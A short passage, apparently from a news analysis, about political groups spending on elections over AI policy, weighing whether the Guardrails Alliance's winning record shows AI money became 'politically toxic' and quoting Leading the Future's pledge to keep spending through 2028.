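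The Guardrails Alliance said it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic". Its perfect record doesn't prove it succeeded, because most of its targets were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares".
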